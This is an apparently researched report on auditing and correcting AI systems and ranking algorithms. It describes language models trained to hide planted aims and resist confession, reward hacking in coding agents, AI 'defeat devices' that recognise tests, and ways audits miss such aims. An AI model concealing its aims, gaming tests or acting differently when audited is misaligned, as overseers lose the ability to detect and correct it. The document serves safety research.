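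To judge *harm*, an auditor has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and it's unclear which alternative to use. The auditor could compare a news feed with a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's or none at all, and might reach a different verdict each time. Not every change in a person is harmful, either, since people read the news to update their beliefs.

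Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a program that chooses maths exercises to improve students' understanding, even though such a program would be useless if it didn't influence them.

An auditor needs different evidence for each element of manipulation. The training set-up can reveal an incentive, and experiments on the system can suggest intent. An auditor could assess covertness by asking users what they think the system is doing, but users may be mistaken, and the question may prompt them to report an influence they hadn't noticed.

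Harm is easier to study when the influence acts quickly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. Honest advice also changes beliefs, so the size of the change doesn't establish manipulation.

### Why the code may not show the aim

Programmers write some manipulation by hand, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and six screens to cancel, and a reviewer can find it in the code. A trained system's code may only predict how long each user will look at each post and rank the posts by that prediction. If angry posts hold people's attention, training will adjust the weights so that those posts score highly, even though no line of code mentions anger.

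Carroll and colleagues think this may partly explain the spread of angry posts and clickbait on social media. They acknowledge that supply and demand could also explain it, but note that companies have had to deliberately demote such content.

How far ahead a system optimises can matter as much as what it optimises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calm post keeps a user on an app for 10 minutes today and 10 minutes tomorrow. An angry post keeps them for only 8 minutes today but makes them check the app more often, so they spend 13 minutes there tomorrow. The totals are

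calm: 10 + 10 = 20 minutes

angry: 8 + 13 = 21 minutes

A system will learn to show the calm post if it maximises one day's use, and the angry post if it maximises two days' use. The code for the two versions could differ by a single number. Carroll and colleagues report that platforms were considering longer-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, and warn that these measures could allow slower forms of manipulation that are harder to detect.

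A company can also reach the same result without writing long-term optimisation into the code. If its engineers regularly retrain the system and keep whichever version earns the most, they are selecting for long-term effects on users, whether or not they know what those effects are.

Language models can learn manipulation in other ways. Their training text includes novels and arguments in which people manipulate each other. Developers also train them to produce answers that human raters approve of, which rewards anything that wins approval. This may be why some models sound authoritative even when they are wrong.

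Published code therefore gives an auditor only part of the evidence. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, Twitter had released parts of its recommendation algorithm but not the models' weights, so outsiders could look for incentives to manipulate in the code but could not examine how the models had learned to respond to them.

### Two aims behind one choice

Without further assumptions, an auditor can't determine a system's aim from its behavior either. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this for inferring people's preferences from their actions. The same mathematics applies to a ranking system.

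They illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who has to call (match her opponent Bob's bet) or fold (give up the hand). Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting as if he holds it. If Alice wants money, she may call because Bob probably doesn't have those cards. If she is in love with Bob and wants him to win, she may call because his confidence suggests he has them. An observer would see the same call in either case, even though the two aims are opposites.

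In general, an observer sees a policy π, which gives the action taken in every situation. Behind it is a reward function R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any aim.

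Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. If the pair (p, R) explains the behaviour, then so does (−p, −R), an agent that wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action for getting it. The second pair is about as simple as the first. A feed that skilfully serves its users would behave exactly like one that aims to harm them and gets every choice wrong.

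People would dismiss the second explanation because they assume that a working system is reasonably good at pursuing its aim. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they can't be learned from observation alone. Given this assumption, experiments become informative about a system's aim. If Alice calls even though she knows Bob has the winning cards, she probably isn't playing for money. An auditor could similarly look for posts that users find informative but leave quickly, and check where the feed ranks them.

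Looking inside the agent can also help. An Alice who wants money would estimate her chances from the cards, while an Alice in love would estimate them from Bob's behaviour. If both were computer programs with accurately named variables, a reader could tell them apart, but a neural network's weights have no names to go by.

Auditors of commercial systems have an advantage over observers of Alice because the developer chose a training objective and can disclose it. But the system may have learned a different goal. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which systems performed perfectly in training but pursued other goals in unfamiliar situations.

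### What each kind of access reveals

Outsiders can examine a feed by creating test accounts. For example, they could compare 100 pairs of accounts that are identical except that one of each pair lingers on angry posts. If the lingering accounts see 40% angry posts after a week and the others see 25%, the auditors would know that the feed responds to lingering. They wouldn't know whether the system treats lingering as a sign of interest or as a weakness to exploit. They also couldn't measure what the feed does to people, because test accounts have no beliefs or moods to change.

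An auditor who queries an algorithm directly has more control, because they can choose every input and repeat it. But Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries, like ordinary software tests, can prove that a failure exists but can't prove that there are none. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't solve these problems, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

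White-box access, which includes a model's weights and internal activity, allows stronger conclusions than queries alone. Casper and colleagues use the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to users' political views. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but one with internal access can train a classifier to read the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier can't tell conservative users from liberal ones, that is much better evidence that the model doesn't treat them differently.

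Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how a company built and uses a system, such as its training data, design documents and internal test results. This information may be the most direct evidence of the incentives and human intent behind manipulation. Documents could establish that a company rewarded viewing time, ran an experiment that showed harm to users, and launched the system anyway.

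Companies worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on a company's servers or work on its premises, as inspectors of nuclear facilities do.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Documents may be incomplete, but queries produce evidence about the audited system itself, and the same methods work whatever is inside it. The paper also argues that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, which is true only if the system can't recognise an audit.

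### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, although they had passed laboratory tests. The case is one of the best-documented examples of software with a hidden purpose, though it isn't manipulation in the usual sense because the software misled regulators, not drivers.

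Regulators tested the cars on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained how the engine software recognised these tests. When the engine started, the software checked whether temperatures and air pressure were in the range expected for a test. It then compared the car's distance over time with the curve that each official test produces. Once the car had strayed too far from all of these curves, the software switched to settings that controlled emissions less strictly. Some later versions also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel, since a car on rollers goes straight.

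The supplier's documentation called this function the "acoustic condition", so a reviewer might have assumed from the name that it dealt with engine noise. Contag and colleagues worked out its purpose by studying the machine code manually, with the help of technical documents that car enthusiasts traded online.

They then built CurveDiff, a program that searches engine software for this device and extracts the settings that control it. It examined 926 software images and found potential defeat devices in 406 of them (44%), covering eight years and more than a dozen vehicle models. The team automatically verified the device's effect on only one part of the engine control system, so the count of 406 is stronger evidence that the software could recognise a test than of everything it did afterwards.

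The researchers had to understand the trick before they could automate the search. They also found a different defeat device, one that relied on a timer, in the Fiat 500X. A search for Volkswagen's distance curves would have missed a device that used only a timer.

Contag and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to discover such software during a standard test. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in a UC San Diego press release, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore" (a dynamometer is the set of rollers). But varying the test can help. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), researchers drove a car through two altered versions of the official European test, staying within 15 km/h of the prescribed speed. One version changed nitrogen oxide emissions by only about 24 mg/km, while the other raised them by 404 mg/km, to 3.24 times the official result.

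Carbon dioxide emissions were lower in both altered drives than in the official one, so the car hadn't simply burned more fuel. The result doesn't prove that anyone meant to cheat, but a regulator could use it to decide which cars to investigate.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI systems can have the same three-part structure as emissions defeat devices: something detects the test, something switches the behaviour, and performance in the test then differs from performance in normal use. An auditor of a chatbot may not know what to measure, whereas emissions auditors can compare their results against a limit in milligrams.

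### Language models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting an objective in a language model and asking someone else to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model that its makers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. Three of the teams found the hidden objective. Such exercises take many hours of expert work, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer.

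In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. One copy secretly tries to make users emotionally attached to it. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

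They planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, the model trained on conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour. In the other, it trained on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further to keep the secret. They did this in two ways as well. One showed the model only examples of good concealment, and the other, called KTO, also penalised confessions. This gives

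14 behaviours × 2 planting methods × 2 concealment methods = 56 models

The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and usually had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The table shows some of the results.

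| Agent's additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Batches of raw text completions | 58.0% |
| Batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies with a prewritten opening | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make a model write something other than a normal reply. One of them, raw text completion, has the model continue a piece of text outside the usual chat format, where its training in concealment may not apply. Another makes the model write the user's next message. With this tool, the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from imaginary users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions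 of the model.

The batches of inputs mattered as much as the methods. When the agent had to write each input itself, the same three methods did no better than chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. The success rate rose to 58% when a second model wrote a varied set of inputs.

Tools that inspect a model's internals did worse overall than the best of these black-box tools, which seems to contradict Casper and colleagues. They did worse partly because the agent had trouble interpreting their output. When the agent examined a model that cheated at programming problems, one such tool detected signs of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Raw text completion and prewritten openings count as black-box because they don't require access to the weights, but many commercial chat services don't offer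 them.

Some tools made the agent perform worse. One steers a model towards honesty by adding to its internal activity a pattern associated with honest answers. The steered models often output false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

The target's training affected the success rate more than most tools did. Models trained on documents and on examples of concealment were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across tools. Models trained on conversations and with KTO were the hardest, at 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat on them by more than 2.1 percentage points.

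The best tool's headline figure hides this difference. Raw text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Since all four groups are the same size, its average on the conversation-trained models must have been

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 ≈ 31%

An auditor who had tested this tool only on document-trained models would have greatly overestimated it. Nobody knows which group most resembles a commercial model with a hidden aim. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that all 56 models may be unrealistically easy to audit, because narrow training tends to leave traces that a more gradually acquired aim might not. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 could also improve on these results.

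### Naming the suspicion in advance

Asking a model whether a text was written with a hidden aim can fail even when the text contains evidence of one. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) instructed a small language model to secretly want to harm the user but behave helpfully. He then removed every answer that looked suspicious, which left ordinary advice on everyday moral dilemmas.

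To detect the instruction, he used the base model, an earlier version that had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. For each answer, he calculated

log P(answer | secretly harmful assistant) − log P(answer | ordinary assistant)

where each P is the probability that the base model gives the answer after reading a short description of that kind of assistant. A single answer reveals little, so he added up the results for 30. Given one batch from the secretly harmful model and one from the ordinary model, this method would give the harmful batch the higher score about 94% of the time. When Amram instead asked the assistant model or GPT-4.1 to decide which kind of assistant had written the answers, neither did better than guessing.

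A single researcher did this work on small models, and the hidden aim came from an instruction instead of training. The method also depends on writing down the suspected aim beforehand, so it can compare "secretly wants to harm" with "ordinary" but can't generate a possibility the auditor hasn't thought of.

### When the auditor's briefing changes the result

Automated auditors also respond to information that has nothing to do with the system under audit. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with Petri, the tool used for the conversation summaries in AuditBench. In Petri, one AI model invents a scenario and plays the user, the target responds, and judge models score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10.

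The researchers studied coding agents and measured reward hacking, defined here as using an illegitimate workaround to appear to complete an impossible task. They ran about 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and briefing. When they gave the auditor a real software project as inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one auditor-target pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs scored close to the minimum with or without the project.

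Giving the auditor records of the target's earlier performance on a related test had the opposite effect. Scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A short description of the related test, without any records, produced most of this increase. The auditor therefore probably benefited mainly from a better idea of how to set up a situation that invites cheating, rather than from learning the target's weaknesses.

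An auditor who reported 1.7 and one who reported 6.1 would thus have examined the same model. A low score may only mean that the auditor didn't create a situation that was tempting enough. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the two other behaviours they tested, including sycophancy, the one closest to manipulation. Even there, the software project seemed to lower one target's scores and raise another's with the same auditor, though the researchers treat these differences as descriptive only.

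### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that one system in ten has a manipulative aim, and that an audit finds such aims 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The probability that a system has the aim even though the audit found nothing is

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045

A clean result therefore lowers the probability from 10% to 4.5%. If the audit finds only 22% of such aims, as with the hardest group in AuditBench, the probability falls only to 8%. Cryptography can hide some behaviours from any efficient test, so these audits would miss them.

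The assumption about false alarms is generous. AuditBench's agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. With an unfamiliar system, someone would have to investigate all ten guesses, and all ten might be wrong. The benchmark had no models without a planted behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one.

Auditors could estimate their own miss rate by planting known behaviours in copies of the system under audit, much as DARPA planted flaws in software to test repair systems. Finding nothing in the real system would mean more if the same auditors had found 19 of 20 planted behaviours. But the audit would still reveal little about behaviours that nobody had thought to plant.

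## Can an AI system correct a ranking algorithm or another AI model?

An AI system can reorder a hostile social media feed within seconds, and a team of AI agents can retrain a small language model to deceive less within two days. In the experiments that showed this, people had already defined the flaw and chosen a way to measure it. The changes also had side effects, such as slightly less enjoyable feeds and models that followed instructions less well.

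### Why a model has no faulty line

A programmer can fix the faulty leap-year function by correcting one condition and changing nothing else. A neural network has no equivalent condition to correct, because each of its layers multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of weights, and a single weight affects its answers to many unrelated questions.

For one layer, simple algebra gives the side effect of a correction. Let k be the list of numbers that reaches the layer for the faulty input, and let r be the difference between the output it should give and the output it gives. The smallest change to the weights that removes this difference is

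Δ = r kᵀ / (k · k)

where kᵀ is k written as a row, and k · k is the sum of its squared entries. For any other input q, the same change shifts the output by

r · (k · q) / (k · k)

If k and q don't overlap, the fraction is zero and the correction doesn't affect q. If the fraction is 0.1, q receives a tenth of the correction even though it didn't need any. A layer that takes in 4,000 numbers can have at most 4,000 inputs that don't overlap with one another, and a language model has to handle far more inputs than that.

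An operator who wants to correct a model can intervene at different depths:

| What changes | What the operator needs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The model's outputs | The whole model |
| Activations | Access to the model's internals while it runs | The stored weights |
| Selected weights | The weights and a place to edit | Most of the weights |
| Weights, by retraining | The weights, training data and computing time | The model's basic design |

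Changes to outputs or activations end as soon as the operator switches them off. To undo weight edits or retraining, the operator needs a saved copy of the old weights.

### Re-ranking feeds on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed what people saw on X without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a server. There, a language model identified the political posts and counted how many of eight attitudes each one expressed, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The server then moved posts that expressed at least four of them. This took about three seconds when someone first opened the feed. The extension did not change X's own ranking model.

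The study ran in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. One experiment, with 727 people, tested reducing exposure to such posts, and another, with 529, tested increasing it. In each, the researchers randomly assigned people to the altered feed or the original one. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days, and the treatment then lasted a week.

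People in the group with less exposure saw 91% fewer of these posts than their control group and afterwards rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). More exposure made people 2.5 degrees colder (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny, but the two experiments support each other because they moved feelings in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues compare the improvement to undoing about three years of growing hostility between the parties.

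People with less exposure also reported less anger and sadness while reading, but not in the survey after the study. The researchers found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X.

The sample included only people who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political. The final survey came a day after the treatment ended, so it couldn't show whether the effect lasts.

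### Five rankers over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a larger experiment to test whether such effects persist. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankers. All five rankers used language models to find posts to promote or add, such as compassionate comments, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from credible outlets.

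On average, the rankers narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. They reduced the study's wider index of polarization by a very small amount, 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues planned to examine ten outcomes, and at the usual 5% threshold, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. But all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, as did the earlier experiment on X, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

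The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also rated their experience slightly worse.

The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, or affect what others chose to post. If a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, users might write less hostile posts to reach more readers. The researchers expect the effect to be larger in that case, but they couldn't test this.

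Removing the ranking algorithm seems to help less. Stray and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which switching people on X between the algorithmic and chronological feeds did not change their hostility towards the other party. Earlier experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had the same result.

### Who decides what a better feed is?

The eight attitudes in the experiment on X come from earlier research on threats to democracy, which gives the choice some scholarly support. But one of them is the "biased evaluation of politicized facts", and people will often disagree when a language model labels their posts as biased. The extension moved posts but didn't delete any. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team was cautious about this because of possible "censorship concerns".

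For the six-month study, the researchers took three rankers from a competition in which a panel of experts judged proposals, and chose the other two themselves. Their stated goal was to make political conflict more constructive, not to end it. The ranker that added news reduced polarization more than the average ranker but also worsened people's experience more, so whether it improved the feed may depend on whether the goal is more civil politics or a better experience for users.

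Re-ranking can also become a form of manipulation. In the experiment on X, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, yet the technique warmed some people's feelings towards their opponents and cooled others'. These people had agreed to take part in a study. A platform that did the same without telling its users would be manipulating their political feelings, even if it meant well. It could instead let users choose a ranker and tell them what each one promotes, but the users who see the most hostile posts might be the least likely to switch.

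### Suppressing planted aims inside a model

An operator with access to a model's activations can try to suppress an unwanted aim before it reaches the output, much as Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring decisions. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, first had to find the aim. They trained a dictionary of features, which are recurring patterns in activations, on four ordinary language models. Then they used it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth model and kept what was left over:

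residual = activations − reconstruction

Anything peculiar to the fifth model should appear in this residual.

The researchers planted three aims, one at a time, in each of two open models, Mistral and Qwen. The aims were to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, to defend the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, and to slip in support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity. They then ranked the features by the difference in residuals between answers that showed the planted aim and ordinary answers. The feature for the planted aim came first in all six runs. Two existing methods, tested only on Mistral, ranked it 9th and 12th.

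Wu and Che then altered the activations along the six highest-ranked directions while the model was writing, and the share of answers that showed the planted aim fell from 100% to zero. Intervening only while the model was reading the prompt changed nothing, even at four times the strength, so the correction has to keep running for as long as the model writes.

The method also needed favourable conditions. The researchers knew each aim and which prompts would bring it out, and they had planted it so strongly that it appeared in every test answer. None of the four reference models had the aim, so the dictionary was unlikely to account for it. If all four had shared it, as language models might share a habit of flattering users, the method would have treated it as normal.

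Unrelated answers never started mentioning the planted topics, but this doesn't show that they were still good. Wu and Che warn that suppression can make answers generic and call their result "diagnostic rather than polished mitigation".

Suppression was less complete for a pattern that nobody had planted. Qwen refused every prompt in one political set, and in another it always argued from law and order instead of individual rights. At the strongest setting, refusals fell to 64% and law-and-order answers to 42%, while 100 answers about subjects such as maths and recipes stayed essentially the same. The four reference models were all trained in the West, and the researchers acknowledge that with a different selection, the method might not have marked Qwen's pattern as unusual. The method measures how a model differs from others, so someone still has to decide whether a difference is a flaw.

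### What repeated weight edits do

Editing the weights makes a correction permanent, so nobody has to intervene each time the model runs. Most research on this concerns outdated facts, such as who holds a political office. In a common approach called locate-then-edit, the editor finds a layer where the model seems to look up the subject and changes its weights so that the subject leads to the new answer. To limit the damage, the editor minimises

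λ₁ · (error on the new facts)² + λ₂ · (change to a sample of old facts)²

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts.

A repair system that fixes flaws as they appear would make such edits one after another, which is the hardest case. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, tested up to 10,000 edits on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. After 2,000 one-by-one edits with two standard methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, new facts no longer took hold and the model became much worse at an unrelated language task. When the researchers calculated all 10,000 edits together, the model remained usable.

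Liu and colleagues explain the difference by how far the weights can drift. The worst-case drift grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but only with the logarithm of that number if the method takes account of them, as AlphaEdit does. Going from 100 edits to 10,000 would multiply the worst-case drift by 100 in the first case but only double it in the second. The researchers propose keeping a running summary of all past edits, so that each new step gives the same result as calculating all the edits together, apart from rounding errors.

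*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a small edit can be large compared with the model's weakest internal signals. Repeated edits then rearrange the patterns the model uses to represent information in general, so the damage can grow faster than the number of edits.

Newer methods seem to hold up better over repeated updates. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that older editors declined sharply on general tasks after 5,000 edits, while its own method still performed well after 20,000. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues largely preserved general abilities through up to 20,000 edits by protecting the parts of the weights most closely tied to those abilities. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes training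 a model on stories that contain the new information. Over five batches of updates, the model lost only a little of what it had learned earlier, and its score on a test of general knowledge did not drop. Each team was testing its own method.

These results may not apply to flaws in behaviour. A model looks up a fact by its subject, so an editor can start there, but a tendency to flatter users can affect answers on any subject.

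### Retraining by automated researchers

Retraining is better suited to such general tendencies. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods to mitigate ten kinds of unwanted behaviour. Earlier, in March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

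| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
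| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Games a measure instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, the researchers picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another model checked the code, and then the agent trained the chosen model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results and continued until they stopped making progress, for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model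 or train on the test questions.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another scores √(0.5 × 0.05), or about 16%, while the ordinary average is 27.5%.

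For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the target's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also used Petri, the auditing tool from the previous section, to simulate conversations of one, three and five turns. The retrained models scored better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

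The agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, the result Anthropic highlights. For sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs that the researchers used to test its components.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The human ideas closed 20% of the gap on deception.

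The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from every attempt. People also could not see whether an idea damaged the model's general abilities, which would give it a score of zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both avoided that damage and scored above zero. Some of those ideas might have succeeded with one round of adjustments.

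The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If all 150 were equally good and random noise in each score had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that agents can search through many known techniques quickly and cheaply. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid each person $150.

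### What the capability check missed

Before accepting a method, the evaluator tested the retrained model on general knowledge, school maths and following instructions. It rejected the method only if, on one of these tests, the retrained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. Because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass.

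Many of them did lose ability. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but if the training had no real effect, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). This is rough because the ten tests used the same questions and some of the same models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check "rules out a collapse" but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. Anthropic's public summary nevertheless says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

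Anthropic has an interest in the result. Its employees and research fellows ran the study, and its Claude models did the research, checked it for cheating, and served as both auditor and judge in the Petri tests. The researchers published their code and benchmarks, so others can repeat the work with different models.

### Failures that nobody has specified

The agents worked on copies of models, not on a system in use. For each failure, people had already supplied a definition, several benchmarks and a target with an obvious problem, so the agents started with what is called an oracle in software repair.

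In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, it produced a version that scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, while Anthropic's full training also has to address problems outside the ten.

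Without a benchmark, the agents would have no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the work of making AI systems safe lacks such a benchmark, because people can't easily judge whether the result is right. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Even agents that could retrain a news feed overnight would need a test that distinguishes serving users from exploiting them before they could correct a hidden aim in the feed.

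## How can a rewrite be checked before it takes effect?

No single check can establish that a rewritten program is correct, so engineers run several, each of which can expose faults that the others miss. The simplest checks, compiling the patch and replaying the original crash, let many wrong patches through. In 2025, Meta tested its Llama 4 Maverick model on AutoPatchBench, a set of faults that fuzzers had found in C and C++ programs. The model produced 73 patches that compiled and stopped the original crash. Of these, 44 passed another ten minutes of fuzzing, 12 of those also behaved like the developers' fix, and security experts judged 5 to be correct. Newer agents write much better patches, as the PatchBench results show, but the two simplest checks still can't establish that a patch is correct.

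### What each check establishes

The leap-year function shows how the checks differ. The faulty version tests only whether a year is divisible by 4. The table compares three patches, assuming the project already has a test for the year 2000.

| Check | Excludes only 1900 | Excludes all centuries | Follows the calendar rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gives the right answer for 1900 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
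| Existing test for 2000 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Changed answers, 1600 to 2399 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Fuzzing for crashes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proof of the calendar rule | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 3,000 live requests about 2026 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Compiling the rewrite shows only that it obeys the rules of the programming language. Rerunning the input that triggered the fault shows only that this input no longer triggers it. Existing tests check only the behaviour somebody thought to test, and sometimes they pass only when the fault is present.

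Comparing the old and new versions on many inputs reveals changes that nobody thought to test for. But a repair is supposed to change some answers, so someone has to decide which changes are right. That is easy when there are only six or eight years to check, and much harder for a large program. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit called PatchDiff, which examined 877 AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. Comparing the patches with the developers' fixes on generated inputs revealed suspicious differences in 260, and the developers' tests had missed 215 of those. Reviewers examined 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Repairs made by a live system would be even harder to check, because nobody would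 have written a fix to compare them with.

Fuzzing usually detects only crashes, so all three leap-year patches pass. It is better than existing tests at catching memory errors but worse at catching wrong answers, so the table's order is only a rough ranking of the checks.

A stricter check can also discard good repairs. Wu and colleagues cite a test of ten repair tools with a filter that rejects patches that change too much about how the program runs. The filter reduced the number of correct top-ranked patches from 176 to 127. With a newer filter, the number was 185.

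### Tests that the repair system has already used

A test provides weaker evidence if the repair system used it to choose the patch. Suppose that a wrong patch has a 20% chance of passing a certain test. If the evaluator holds the test back until the end, it will let through 20% of wrong patches. If an agent can run the test after each attempt, and makes five independent wrong attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

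1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

The agent doesn't need to read the test for this to happen. It only needs to know whether each attempt passed.

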